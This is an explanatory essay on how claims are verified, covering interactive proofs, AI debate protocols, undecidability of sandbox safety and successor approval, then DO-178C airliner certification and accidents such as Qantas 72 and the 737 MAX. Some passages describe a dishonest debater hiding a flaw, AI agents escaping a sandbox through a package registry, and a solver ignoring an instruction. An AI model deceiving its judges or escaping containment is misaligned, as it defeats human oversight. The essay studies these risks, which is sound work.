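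To do this, the verifier needs unpredictable random numbers, simple arithmetic and a record of the conversation. It also needs the complete formula for *g*, because only the last step connects the prover's answers to the original question.

Questioning two provers separately gives a verifier still more power. The theorem that Lu and colleagues helped to formalise shows that two provers that share quantum entanglement but cannot communicate can, in theory, convince a verifier that a program eventually stops, however long that would take. But Lu and colleagues also describe how a gap in the analysis of one test affected four published results, including the original proof of this theorem. A weaker test was later enough to repair two of the four, including this one.

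### Certificates anyone can check

An interactive proof convinces only someone who trusts that the questions were random. To publish a proof, a prover can instead calculate the random numbers for those questions from a cryptographic hash of its own messages (a short, random-looking string computed from them), which should prevent it from steering the numbers in its favour. This protection is weaker than sum-check's, because a prover that can break the cryptography could forge a proof.

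Such proofs are already in use on blockchains. StarkWare's S-two system certifies that a program ran to completion, and others can check the certificate without rerunning the program. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* describes how the system represents a run as tables of numbers that must satisfy certain polynomial equations. It proves in Lean that tables satisfying these equations imply a genuine run, unless the random number falls in a small set of bad values. Users still have to trust the cryptography and some code not modeled in Lean. They also have to decide whether the program was the right one to run.

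### Debate

Most questions people ask AI systems are not written as polynomials. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018) that two AI systems argue before a human judge. They proved that if both debaters play perfectly, a judge limited to polynomial time can reach the right answer to any question in PSPACE. With a single adviser, the same judge could handle only questions where a short proof can be checked, such as whether a graph can be coloured with a given number of colours so that no two neighbours match.

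For example, in the game of Hex, one debater claims that Red can force a win and plays Red's moves, while the other plays Blue's. The judge follows only this one line of play, out of an enormous number, and looks at the final board to see who won. If Red does have a winning strategy, a perfect debater will beat every reply. If not, a perfect opponent will find a reply that refutes the claim. But the theorem assumes that the judge gets the last small question right, and perfect play can take an impossible amount of computation.

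In 2020 Beth Barnes and Christiano described a related difficulty, the *obfuscated arguments problem*. A dishonest debater can offer a long argument with a flaw that neither side can find. Suppose the debater claims that Cole's number, 2^67 − 1, is prime, and divides this claim into about 12,000 smaller ones: there is no factor in the first million numbers, none in the second million, and so on up to the square root. An opponent with only Lucas's test knows that one of these claims is false, but not which. If the opponent can challenge only one, it will almost certainly pick a true one and lose.

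In this example the opponent could present Lucas's test instead, but many questions have no such alternative. The judge can't believe a debater who says there must be a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest debater could say the same about a sound argument. The topologists with contradictory proofs faced much the same problem.

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras consider tasks that somebody could do by following an explicit procedure, some steps of which may call for human judgement. One debater sets out the steps, the other names one it disputes, and the human judges only that step. The honest debater needs to do little more work than the procedure requires, even against an opponent with vastly more computing power. In the simplest version, the number of human judgements does not grow with the length of the procedure.

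This avoids obfuscation because the honest debater can check every step. But it requires a procedure that people can break into steps they can judge and that the debater can carry out in a reasonable time. If people's judgements vary, small changes in those judgements also must not affect the result too much. The theorem does not cover an AI system that reaches correct answers by a kind of intuition it cannot explain.

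The same three researchers tried to relax this requirement in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). A prover divides its claim into smaller ones, and an estimator estimates the probability that each is true, so it does not have to find the flaw. The prover then picks an estimate and argues that it is too high or too low, and the debate moves to that smaller claim. A prover that does not know where the flaw is will struggle to identify a bad estimate. An honest debater can therefore win with about as much computing power as its opponent.

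The guarantee assumes *stability*, meaning that very small changes in the estimates must not change the conclusion. Long deductions tend to be unstable because small doubts about each step add up. With 12,000 independent steps, raising the confidence in each from 99.99 to 99.999 per cent raises the confidence in the whole argument from about 30 to 89 per cent. The protocol seems better suited to conclusions with several separate lines of support, while proof assistants work well for long deductions. Experiments are needed to show how real models and judges behave in a debate.

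### Undecidable questions and provable programs

Some questions cannot be answered by any general method. Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide whether any given program eventually stops. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this to every property of what a program computes, except properties that all programs have or none do.

Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*, apply similar reasoning to whether a program will escape a sandbox. A program that escapes can be modified to first run a harmless simulation of another program, so that it escapes only if the simulated program stops. Anyone with a perfect test for escape could therefore decide whether any given program stops, which Turing proved impossible.

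But this rules out only a test that works for *every* program. Consider one that starts a counter at 0 and adds 2 forever. We can easily prove that the counter never reaches 7 without watching it forever, because it starts even, adding 2 keeps it even, and 7 is odd. A property like evenness, which holds at the start and is preserved by every step, is called an *invariant*. Engineers can design a program around an invariant so that a short proof covers every possible run.

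A certifier can also refuse any program that comes without a proof. This rejects some safe programs, but it approves no dangerous ones as long as the proof checking is sound and the specification is right. Arguments from Rice's theorem therefore apply much more strongly to a supervisor who must judge every system they are given than to one who can require systems built for verification. Trained neural networks may not be able to meet that requirement.

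### The logical form of a safety claim

Kang and Kim's paper, which appeared in November 2026, compares the July attack on Hugging Face with OpenAI's release of mathematical manuscripts in October. They argue that in both cases a statistical model proposed candidates, either attacks or proofs, and a program tested each one. The difference lies in the form of the claim that people wanted to establish:

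- *Provability:* there is a *p* such that *p* is a proof of the statement.
- *Safety:* for every input *x* and every number of steps *s*, running the program on *x* for *s* steps causes no violation.

Logicians call the first form Σ1 and the second Π1. One example proves a Σ1 claim, such as "this system has a weakness." An attacker therefore needs to find only one weakness, but no finite list of passed tests proves that the system has none.

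Kang and Kim prove that a better model cannot remove this difference. Any search that always stops after some computable number of attempts will find no weakness in infinitely many programs that have one. If there were only finitely many such programs, the search plus a table of them would be the perfect test that Turing ruled out. The theorem does not establish how often this happens with programs that people actually write, and a better search still finds more weaknesses.

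Security claims resemble some mathematical ones. Fermat's Last Theorem is also a claim that no example exists, and mathematicians proved it. Kang and Kim accept that a proof can establish safety in the same way, and they recommend designing systems that contain AI agents so that a safety proof exists before deployment. But they count only a proof as assurance, which leaves no room for evidence that makes safety likely, the kind most engineers rely on.

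By their account, four things can still be wrong even when there is a proof: the proof checker, the axioms, the definitions, and the match between the mathematical model and the deployed system. The July escape was a failure of that match. OpenAI's tests treated the package registry only as a source of software for agents to fetch, but agents could also make the real registry send requests elsewhere. A valid safety proof based on the same assumption would not have stopped them.

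### Certifying a stronger reasoner

For a safety proof of this kind to be correct, its axioms only need to be consistent. Suppose they implied that a program was safe when an attack existed. Tracing the attack step by step would then prove from the same axioms that the program is unsafe, so the axioms would be inconsistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, the axioms cannot prove their own consistency, so the grounds for believing it have to come from outside them.

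This causes trouble for a reasoner that wants to approve a successor. Researchers call the problem *Vingean reflection*, after the writer Vernor Vinge, who observed that people cannot predict in detail what a much more intelligent being will do. The reasoner therefore has to argue in general terms. If it knows that the successor acts only after proving an action safe, it still needs a principle such as "whatever the successor can prove is true" to conclude that all the successor's actions will be safe.

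Löb's 1955 theorem rules out this principle when the original system and its successor use the same axioms. If a system proves "if P is provable, then P is true" for some statement P, it can already prove P. A system that proved this for every statement could therefore prove every statement, including 0 = 1. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this the "Löbian obstacle" in 2013. A successor with stronger axioms is no easier to approve, because it can prove everything the original can and more.

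A reasoner can approve a successor with weaker axioms if it can prove that those axioms are reliable, but each generation must then be weaker than the last. Another approach uses probability instead of proof. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, describes a reasoner that comes to trust its own future beliefs without proving them correct. This trust does not guarantee that any particular successor is reliable.

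The obstacle applies only to approving proofs in advance. If the successor hands over each proof before acting, a small kernel can check it, and nobody needs a general principle about what the successor can prove. A successor with stronger axioms would first have to persuade people to accept them, as happened with the axioms about very large infinite sets. But the successor has to wait for a check each time and express the safety of each action as a formal statement.

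### Stating the question

All of these methods require somebody to state the question exactly before checking begins. Philipp found that a solver called Sundance ignored instructions to withdraw an assumption. It produced a valid proof that the assumptions, including the one it should have dropped, contradicted one another. A verified checker accepted the proof because it had been given the same wrong formula.

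Debate comes closest to working without a formal statement, because a human judge can answer small questions in ordinary language. But its theorems still assume that those answers are right and that together they settle the larger question. These assumptions are easy to satisfy for a question like "Does this colouring avoid one-colour triples?", but nobody yet has an agreed set of small questions whose answers would settle "Is this AI system pursuing the goals its owners gave it?"

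## How DO-178C certifies airliner software

Aviation authorities approve an airliner's software mainly on *process evidence*, meaning records of how people specified, built, reviewed and tested it. DO-178C (*Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification*) lists what those records have to show. The authorities seldom receive a proof that the software is safe.

RTCA and EUROCAE publish the standard jointly. RTCA is an American advisory body whose recommendations guide the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and EUROCAE is its European counterpart, which issues the same text as ED-12C. A joint committee wrote this edition between 2005 and 2011. In the conference talk *DO-178C*, Brosgol and Comar (2010) counted about 110 regular participants, half from the United States and half from Europe. The participants worked for aircraft manufacturers and their suppliers, government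 agencies, and companies that sell software tools. The committee needed near-unanimity to accept a text and had instructions to change as little as possible, so most of the approach dates from the previous edition, DO-178B, published in 1992.

Companies do not have to use DO-178C. An FAA advisory circular, *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), recognises it as one acceptable way to comply with the regulations. A company that chooses it should meet every objective that applies to its software. The European regulator, EASA, recognises it in a closely matching document, *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*.

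### From a hazard to a software level

A hypothetical airliner has a flight-control computer that stops the pilot from raising the nose so far that the wings stall. The computer monitors the *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wings meet the oncoming air, and limits it to 14 degrees.

Engineers assess the safety of the whole aircraft before anyone applies DO-178C. Ansys' *What is DO-178C* names a separate standard, ARP4754B, as the guide for this stage. The engineers ask what could happen if each function went wrong. If the computer applied the limit by mistake just after take-off, the pilot might be unable to climb, and the aircraft could crash. They would call this a catastrophic failure and assign the software to Level A, the strictest of five levels.

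| Level | Worst effect of a software failure | Objectives | Objectives needing independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: the aircraft cannot continue to fly and land safely | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people on board | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major: discomfort and possibly injuries | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor: some inconvenience | 26 | 2 |
| E | None | 0 | 0 |

The totals come from Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools. Its counts of objectives requiring independence are three higher at each level than those in other sources, with 33 instead of 30 at Level A. The extra three are probably the objectives about dealing with the certification authority. Rapita Systems counts five independent objectives at Level D, and *Explicate ’78*, a NASA study of the standard by Holloway and Graydon (2018), describes two objectives for quality assurance and three for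 dealing with the authority at that level. Of these five, Brosgol and Comar's breakdown of the previous edition marks only the two for quality assurance as needing independence, so the lower figures seem right.

When an objective must be met "with independence", somebody other than the developer must check it. According to LDRA's *Safety Assurance Through Independent Verification*, the purpose is to stop one person's misreading from affecting both the software and the check on it. The checker can work for the same company, and a suitable tool can sometimes do the check instead. Where independence applies, the person who writes the source code cannot also write the tests of its detailed requirements, but may write tests of the more general ones. Independence gives some protection against a programmer's mistake, but less against an ambiguous requirement that both people misread.

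Level A has only two more objectives than Level B. One is a stricter measure of how well the tests exercise the program's logic, and the other is a check on any machine code the compiler added without a clear counterpart in the source. The bigger difference is that Level A requires independence for 12 more objectives.

### From a requirement to code and back

The aircraft's designers give the software team a system requirement: in flight, limit the pilot's nose-up command if the angle of attack is above 14 degrees, or if it will pass 14 degrees within a second at its current rate. The team then works through several stages:

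1. *High-level requirements* state what the software must do, including details such as how quickly it must respond to a new sensor reading.
2. *Low-level requirements* are detailed enough for a programmer to write code from them. One of them might define three true-or-false values, A for "the aircraft is in the air", B for "the angle is above the limit" and C for "the angle will pass the limit within a second", and require the limit to apply when "A and (B or C)" is true.
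3. The programmer writes source code for that rule, and a compiler turns it into a program that the flight-control computer can run.
4. Testers work out from the requirements what the program should do, then run it and compare. They try ordinary values, such as 10 and 16 degrees, and abnormal ones, such as a reading from a broken sensor.

At each stage, reviewers check that the new, more detailed description agrees with the previous one. The team also records *trace links* between each requirement, the code that implements it and the tests that check it.

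People can follow these links in both directions. The 14-degree requirement should lead to some code and at least one test, and if it doesn't, the team has forgotten something. If a piece of code doesn't lead back to a requirement, the program may do something that nobody asked for. A link only records that somebody thought two items belonged together, so a reviewer still has to read both. Engineers cannot trace a neural network this way, because no part of it corresponds to a single requirement.

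Sometimes the team adds a requirement of its own. Suppose it decides to ignore any sensor reading that differs from the last one by more than five degrees, assuming such a jump is electrical noise. DO-178C calls this a *derived requirement*, and the team has to report it to the engineers responsible for the aircraft's safety, who might know that a strong gust can cause a real jump of that size.

The software team does not have to decide whether 14 degrees is the right limit. If these wings stall at 12 degrees, the team could meet all 71 objectives and deliver a program that meets its requirements but still lets the aircraft stall. In *Towards Understanding the DO-178C / ED-12C Assurance Case*, Holloway therefore accepts the common remark that DO-178C is not strictly a safety standard. It covers whether software meets its requirements, while other people are responsible for making sure that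 meeting them is enough for safety.

### Testing one decision

Testers could try the rule "A and (B or C)" with all eight combinations of true and false, but a rule with 20 conditions has more than a million. DO-178C instead requires increasing amounts of *structural coverage*, a measure of how much of the program the tests have exercised.

Level C requires statement coverage, so every statement must run at least once. One test that turns the limit on would do this for the code that applies it. Level B also requires decision coverage, so every decision must come out both true and false, which takes two tests here. Level A adds *modified condition/decision coverage* (MC/DC), in which the tests must show that each condition can change the result by itself. Four tests are enough for this rule:

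| Test | A: in the air | B: above the limit | C: about to pass the limit | Does the limit apply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTF | true | true | false | yes |
| FTF | false | true | false | no |
| TFF | true | false | false | no |
| TFT | true | false | true | yes |

The first two tests differ only in A, and the result changes. The result also changes between TTF and TFF, which differ only in B, and between TFF and TFT, which differ only in C. A decision with *n* conditions needs at least *n* + 1 tests, so 20 conditions might need only 21.

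The extra tests can expose mistakes. If the programmer had left out C, the first two tests would still give the right answers, but TFT would fail. If the programmer had written "A and B and C", TTF would fail.

However, suppose the programmer misplaced the brackets and wrote "(A and B) or C". This version passes all four tests. The tests also achieve full MC/DC for the faulty code, since each condition still changes the result in the same pairs of tests. Yet the faulty version applies the limit whenever C is true, even on the ground, so it could hold the nose down while the pilot was trying to take off. Testing all eight combinations would expose the mistake. A tester who read the words "in flight" and tried a rising angle on the runway would also find it, but MC/DC does not require that test.

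MC/DC also cannot reveal a condition that everyone has forgotten. If the limit should be lower when ice has formed on the wings and no requirement mentions ice, the code will have no ice condition for the tests to cover.

Holloway stresses that structural coverage is a check on the tests, not a kind of testing. Testers first write tests from the requirements and then measure which code those tests reached. Brosgol and Comar list four explanations for code that no test reached. The team may have forgotten a requirement or a test, which it then has to add. The code may be dead, meaning it serves no purpose, and the team removes it. Or the team may have deliberately switched the code off on this aircraft, and it has to show that the code cannot run.

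MC/DC was a compromise. According to Holloway, the committee behind the 1992 edition wanted Level A tests to explore all of a program's logic, but considered this impractical. It instead adapted a method used to test electronic hardware, drawing on experience from three aircraft programmes.

### Trusting tools and proofs

Engineers use other programs to write and check aircraft software, and those programs can have faults too. If a tool replaces or reduces some of the work DO-178C requires, and nobody checks its output separately, DO-178C also requires evidence that the tool is reliable. This is called *tool qualification*, and a companion document, DO-330, describes the evidence.

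The evidence a tool needs depends on the harm it could do. A program that generates code for the aircraft could insert an error, so for Level A software it needs the highest of five qualification levels, which is about as demanding as Level A itself. A program that only measures test coverage could miss an error but could not create one, so it needs only the lowest level. Its users must define what they need it to do and show that the installed tool does it, but they need not examine its design. A tool that checks the code can also need a level in between. Brosgol and Comar give the example of a proof tool whose results the team also uses to justify doing fewer tests. A fault in this tool could hide an error that the skipped tests would have found.

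The same rules seem to apply to an AI model that writes aircraft code. The model would need qualification if it also reviewed the code, but not if people still carried out every required review and test.

Another companion document, DO-333, explains when a formal proof can count towards certification. The method must be sound, meaning that it must never report that a property holds when it might not, though it may raise false alarms. For the angle limit, a proof could cover every possible sensor reading, including the combination that the four MC/DC tests missed.

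Proofs usually concern the source code, so engineers also have to show that the proved property holds after compilation. They must still test the program on the real computer, because a mathematical model of the program does not establish how the hardware will behave.

Airbus was using proof in this way before DO-333 existed. It used a tool called Caveat to prove that individual functions in some of the A380's software met their low-level requirements, and these proofs replaced tests of those functions. Airbus has also used Astrée, a program that analyses source code, to show that certain errors, such as division by zero, cannot occur while flight-control software is running.

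### Who checks compliance

The developer produces the evidence, and somebody else must decide whether it is good enough. In the United States, that person is often a Designated Engineering Representative, an engineer the FAA authorises to judge compliance on its behalf. Some are independent consultants, while others work for the company whose software they are judging. The FAA can also authorise a manufacturer to run a department that does this work.

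The FAA may decide not to take a direct part in reviewing the software. Under its circular, developers can then treat the objectives for dealing with the FAA as met once they have produced the required records. The FAA can still ask to see any of the data.

This arrangement exists partly because the FAA could not employ enough people to read every requirement, test and review for every aircraft. A manufacturer's engineers also know the product better than a visiting inspector would. But they depend on the manufacturer for their jobs, and their colleagues may be waiting for an approval to begin deliveries. In Hardwig's terms, the FAA relies on people who have the evidence but also have an incentive to accept it.

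Assessors can also disagree about what an objective requires. Brosgol and Comar write that the committee wanted to reduce the need for subjective judgement, and that many of the people who evaluate software are not experts in programming languages and justifiably worry about unfamiliar techniques. Holloway and Graydon cite reports that some assessors demand much more work than others. They suspect this is partly because DO-178C seldom explains its objectives. An assessor who does not know an objective's purpose has to guess how much evidence would satisfy it.

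### Three billion hours without a failure

Rapita Systems lists the failure rates that go with each level. For a catastrophic failure, the rate is at most one in a billion hours, so it would be impractical to check by running the finished software and counting failures.

Suppose a program fails at a constant average rate of λ times per hour. The chance that it runs for *T* hours without failing is e^(−λ*T*). If testers see no failures in *T* hours, they can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below the value of λ for which this chance is only 5 per cent:

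e^(−λ*T*) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20)/*T* ≈ 3/*T*.

To show that the failure rate is below one in a billion per hour, testers would need about three billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years. Testing a thousand copies at once would still take about 340 years. The calculation also assumes that the test conditions match real flights, that the testers notice every failure and that nobody changes the program in the meantime.

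Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA used calculations of this kind in 1993 to argue that nobody could measure such low failure rates by testing. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year. They pointed out that if you start with no strong opinion about a program's failure rate, and then see it run for *T* hours without failing, you should give it only about an even chance of running another *T* hours without failing. A year without failures is therefore weak evidence that the program will run for the next thousand years without one.

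Testing works much better for less serious failures. Rapita Systems gives a rate of one per 100,000 hours for major failures, which correspond to Level C. Testers could demonstrate that rate with 300,000 hours of testing, which a hundred copies running in parallel would complete in about four months.

Since nobody can measure the rate at Level A, the standard focuses on how people build the software. Brosgol and Comar quote Gérard Ladier of Airbus, who later co-chaired the committee: "You can't deliver clean water in a dirty pipe." They also quote a less flattering description by the computer scientist John Rushby: "Because we cannot demonstrate how well we've done, we'll show how hard we've tried."

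Ladier's comparison is a good argument against careless development, since a team that loses track of its requirements will probably make mistakes. But it does not show that a careful team's software will fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours, and no calculation derives that rate from the 71 objectives.

### The argument DO-178C leaves out

DO-178C lists its objectives but mostly omits the reasons for them. In work for the FAA, Holloway and Graydon tried to reconstruct those reasons. They wrote them as an *assurance case*, a structured argument that gives the evidence for each claim and explains why that evidence is sufficient. They used the wording of the standard and its official explanations wherever they could, and avoided guessing at reasons that neither contained.

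In simplified form, the main argument is:

1. The system requirements include everything that the software must do for the aircraft to be safe enough.
2. The high-level requirements correctly express the system requirements.
3. The finished program correctly carries out the high-level requirements.
4. Therefore the software is safe enough.

The first step is an assumption because the separate safety assessment has to establish it. If it is true, correct software is also safe. Holloway and Graydon think the assumption is reasonable for aircraft, where regulators require such an assessment. They warn that it would not work in industries where programmers write their own requirements. They also wonder how long assessing safety can stay separate from checking that software is correct, as software takes over more of an aircraft's functions.

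A second argument gives reasons for confidence in the first. It covers, for example, whether the team planned its work, tracked versions and tested thoroughly. Holloway and Graydon place all the differences between Levels A and B in this second argument. The basic claim is therefore the same at both levels, that the software meets its requirements, but Level A certification gives more reason to believe it.

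Holloway and Graydon had trouble finding out why the evidence should be sufficient. At Level D, for example, the team has to show that its high-level requirements agree with the system requirements, are accurate and consistent, and have trace links. At Level C, it must also show that the high-level requirements can be verified and follow the team's written standards, and that any algorithms in them are accurate. Neither the standard nor its official explanation gives a reason why the shorter list is enough for Level D. Holloway and Graydon could write only that meeting the objectives is sufficient, which repeats the claim without supporting it.

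The committee had tried to write down its reasons but could not agree on them. Holloway and Graydon recall that members broadly agreed that nearly all the objectives were necessary, but disagreed about why, and even more about which levels each should apply to. Holloway reports that the official explanation for statement coverage at Level C is that it was "deemed satisfactory".

They also found that no objective requires anyone to show that the high-level or low-level requirements are complete, even though every document that serves as evidence is supposed to be complete under DO-178C. It is much easier for a reviewer to compare the software with a written requirement than to notice that one is missing, as the requirement about ice was.

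Martyn Thomas, a British software engineer, had objected to the whole approach in 2005, when the committee was starting work. In a mailing-list message that Brosgol and Comar reproduce, he wrote that the link between a system's development process and its properties is "simply too weak to justify any confidence" in its safety. He wanted certification to depend on mathematical reasoning about the finished system. Four months earlier, Holloway had complained to the same list that standards like DO-178B were becoming hard to justify on technical grounds.

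The committee kept the existing approach mainly because it seemed to work. Brosgol and Comar report that no one had died on a commercial flight because of software certified to Level A. They add that safety cases, the main alternative, tend to consider one hazard at a time, although most accidents have several causes. By 2012 Holloway also thought there was strong evidence that the standard had succeeded, and cited the accident record. But a good record results from the whole system of pilots, safety assessments, backup equipment and software, so it cannot show which of the 71 objectives contributed, or whether a team could have skipped half of them without harm.

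Thomas seems right that nobody has demonstrated the link between process and safety, but his criticism fits some objectives better than others. Testers who run the program on the flight-control computer and reviewers who compare the code with its requirements are examining the product itself. The link is weakest for objectives about plans and records, which give only indirect evidence about the software. The mathematical reasoning Thomas preferred would catch the misplaced bracket, but it would also depend on somebody having chosen the right limit.

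Both approaches also assume that the developers are trying to get the software right. Independent checks make it harder for one dishonest engineer to hide a fault. But a single producer that wrote the requirements, code, tests and trace links could make them all agree, and a reviewer who only compared them would find nothing wrong.

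## Accidents, service records and experiments on certified software

Accident investigations and laboratory experiments give more precise evidence about certified software than its good safety record does, because they can show which checks missed a fault and why.

### The service record

In 2012 Holloway could still write that nobody had attributed a fatal airliner accident to a software error. He also credited software with preventing accidents. Crews used to fly working aircraft into the ground by mistake fairly often, but a warning system that relies heavily on software has nearly ended such crashes.

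This is a good record, but it is weak evidence for the failure rate that Level A software is supposed to achieve. Before the pandemic, the world's jet airliners flew roughly 60 million hours a year, so they would need about 50 years to fly the three billion failure-free hours required to demonstrate that rate. They also run many different programs, and each needs its own evidence. Airbus's A330 and A340 had flown about 28 million hours between them when investigators counted in 2011. If their software had never failed, those hours would have shown only that it fails less than about once in nine million hours.

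Nobody can compare the service records of certified and uncertified flight-control software on airliners, because regulators do not let airlines carry passengers on aircraft whose flight-control software has skipped certification. The record also includes only the failures that somebody notices. If three computers do the same calculation and one gets it wrong, the other two can outvote it without passengers noticing the error.

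### Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008, a Qantas A330 flying from Singapore to Perth suddenly pitched down while cruising at 37,000 feet. This threw almost everyone without a seat belt to the ceiling and injured at least 119 of the 315 people on board, 12 of them seriously. *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, traces the accident to a faulty sensor unit and a flaw in the flight-control software.

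The aircraft had three such units, each supplying a value for the angle of attack. One began sending short bursts of wrong data, probably because it sometimes attached the value of one measurement to the label of another. The other two worked normally throughout the flight.

The flight-control computers compared all three values but normally used the average of the first two. If one of those two suddenly differed from the others, the computers used a remembered value for 1.2 seconds instead. This worked well for a single spike, but a second spike 1.2 seconds after the first could get through, because it arrived just as the computers stopped using the remembered value. If the true angle were 2 degrees and the spike 50, for example, the average would jump to 26 degrees, and the computers would push the nose down to prevent a stall that was not happening.

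The safety assessment should have identified this flaw. Airbus had used peer reviews, a system safety assessment, simulations and tests, but the ATSB found that Airbus had not fully considered in any of them what frequent spikes from one unit could do. Measuring structural coverage would not have helped, since tests can run every line of the program without sending two spikes 1.2 seconds apart. A formal proof might have helped, but only if someone had tried to prove that one faulty unit could not force the nose down, and had assumed that spikes could come at any moment.

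Airbus developed this system in 1991 and 1992, mostly before DO-178B came out, so the case is evidence about this general kind of process and not about the later standards in particular.

The ATSB classed the event as hazardous, one grade below catastrophic. Certification allows about one hazardous failure in ten million hours. This was the only known case in 28 million hours, so the ATSB judged the flaw to be within that limit, though Airbus still redesigned the algorithm. With only one event on record, the true rate could plausibly be as high as one in six million hours.

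### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. The crashes killed 346 people.

The MAX's engines are larger and mounted further forward than those on earlier 737s, and they tend to push the nose up when the angle of attack is already high. Boeing added a function called MCAS to counteract this by tilting the horizontal tail. MCAS relied on one angle-of-attack sensor at a time. On the Lion Air flight, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high, probably because a repair shop had calibrated it wrongly. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the pilots pulled it back up each time until they lost control.

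The MCAS software met its requirements. An earlier version of those requirements was less dangerous, because MCAS also needed a high g-force to activate and could move the tail by only 0.6 degrees at a time. Boeing later wanted MCAS to work at low speeds, where the g-force is not high, so it removed the g-force condition and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees.

The safety assessment should have caught this fault too. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee found in its final report (2019) that Boeing had classed an unintended activation in normal flight as only a major failure. Boeing therefore did not have to do the detailed analysis that hazardous and catastrophic failures require. The American National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) criticised an assumption behind that classification, that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem. Boeing had simulated an unintended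 activation, but without the other alarms that a false sensor reading sets off.

The FAA had the next chance to find the problem. It had delegated much of the approval work to Boeing employees. The Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), by an international panel of regulators, found that the FAA had received information about MCAS in fragments, through separate groups. The panel believed that if FAA specialists had known the details, they would probably have demanded more analysis, which would probably have revealed that the tail could overpower the pilots' controls.

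The House Transportation Committee's final report (2020) says that in a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended activation of MCAS and considered the result catastrophic. Several Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about this, but the committee found no evidence that they had told the FAA. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, although a jury acquitted the one who stood trial. Hardwig's chain of trust broke here because people who had the evidence did not pass it on.

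The first crash became part of the MAX's service record. In December 2018, FAA staff estimated that without a fix, the MAX might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and the second crash came three months later.

Whether Holloway's 2012 statement is still true depends on whether mistakes in the requirements count as software errors. Nobody has shown that the code disagreed with its requirements, so the statement holds if only coding errors count. But the passengers' safety also depended on the requirements being right.

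### The Airbus A320 recall

On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched down in smooth air. It lost only about 100 feet, but 18 passengers and four flight attendants suffered minor injuries. BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from the French accident investigators, gives the duration as four or five seconds and suggests that the pitch-down happened as control switched between the aircraft's two elevator aileron computers (ELACs).

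Four weeks later Airbus told airlines to change the software in these computers before the next flight. According to the alert, Airbus' *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025), version L104 of the software is vulnerable to solar flares, but earlier versions are not. In the worst case, the elevators on the tail could move without a command and overload the aircraft's structure. Airlines had to reinstall the previous version, L103+, which took about three hours of work per aircraft. Airbus (2025) reported that by 1 December fewer than 100 of around 6,000 potentially affected aircraft still needed the change. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) puts the number of affected aircraft in the United States at about 550.

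The suspected cause is a *bit flip*, in which a high-energy particle hits a chip and changes a 0 to a 1 or the reverse. According to *Single Event Upset*, by the Belgian space-weather centre SIDC, Airbus tested many possible causes on a simulator connected to real aircraft parts and ruled out everything except radiation. SIDC thinks a cosmic ray from outside the solar system is more likely than a solar flare, because no burst of solar particles was under way that day.

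This is reasoning by elimination, which is only as good as its list of alternatives. The ATSB went through a similar list for the sensor unit on Qantas 72. It found most of the possible triggers unlikely and concluded that it had too little evidence to tell whether a particle was involved.

Investigators have been more cautious than Airbus. The NTSB's preliminary findings, which the independent database NTSB Reports (2025) reproduces, mention a concern with the design of the ELAC software as a "possible contributing factor". EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), issued in July, uses the same phrase for a malfunction of the computer.

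In *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, Daniels (2026) finds the event surprising because engineers have long known about bit flips. He helped write DO-178C, whose supporting documents list more than two dozen ways to protect software against bit flips. He also worked as a developer on the A380's landing gear, where the software kept three copies of every critical value, one with all its 0s and 1s swapped. If a particle changed one copy, the program could restore it from the other two. Daniels suspects that bit flips are common at cruising altitude and that most designs tolerate them.

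He guesses that L104 added a function whose results no other channel checked, and that the software did not protect the function's data well enough. If so, the failure was in the safety analysis of the change, where engineers should have asked which new values a bit flip could corrupt and what would catch the error. Tests would probably have missed the problem unless the testers deliberately corrupted the memory while the program was running.

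It is also unclear from the outside who was responsible for that step. Thales makes the ELAC, but according to a message in the mailing-list discussion *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, Thales told Reuters that it was not responsible for the software behind the function in question. The sender was astonished that engineers had got the design right, developed it further and then got it wrong.

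Airbus had installed L104 under a modification with "Safety Beyond Standard" in its title, so the update was apparently meant to make the aircraft safer. The case shows that a service record can lose much of its value when the software is updated. The hours flown with L103+ were good enough evidence about that version for regulators to have thousands of aircraft switched back to it. They were much weaker evidence about L104, even though most of the design was presumably the same.

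### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Aircraft designers often protect against faults by having several computers do the same job. If the computers run the same program, they share its mistakes, so some designers have separate teams write different programs. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently.

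Students at two American universities independently wrote 27 programs from the same specification. The programs had to determine from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson accepted each program only after it passed 200 tests, then ran all 27 on a million random inputs. Six never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99 per cent of the time.

But they failed together far too often. Two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, when independence predicts about 126. On two inputs, eight of the 27 failed at once. The published counts also show what this does to a system in which three programs vote and the majority wins:

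| System | Failures per million inputs |
|---|---|
| One program, on average | about 700 |
| Three programs voting, as measured | about 37 |
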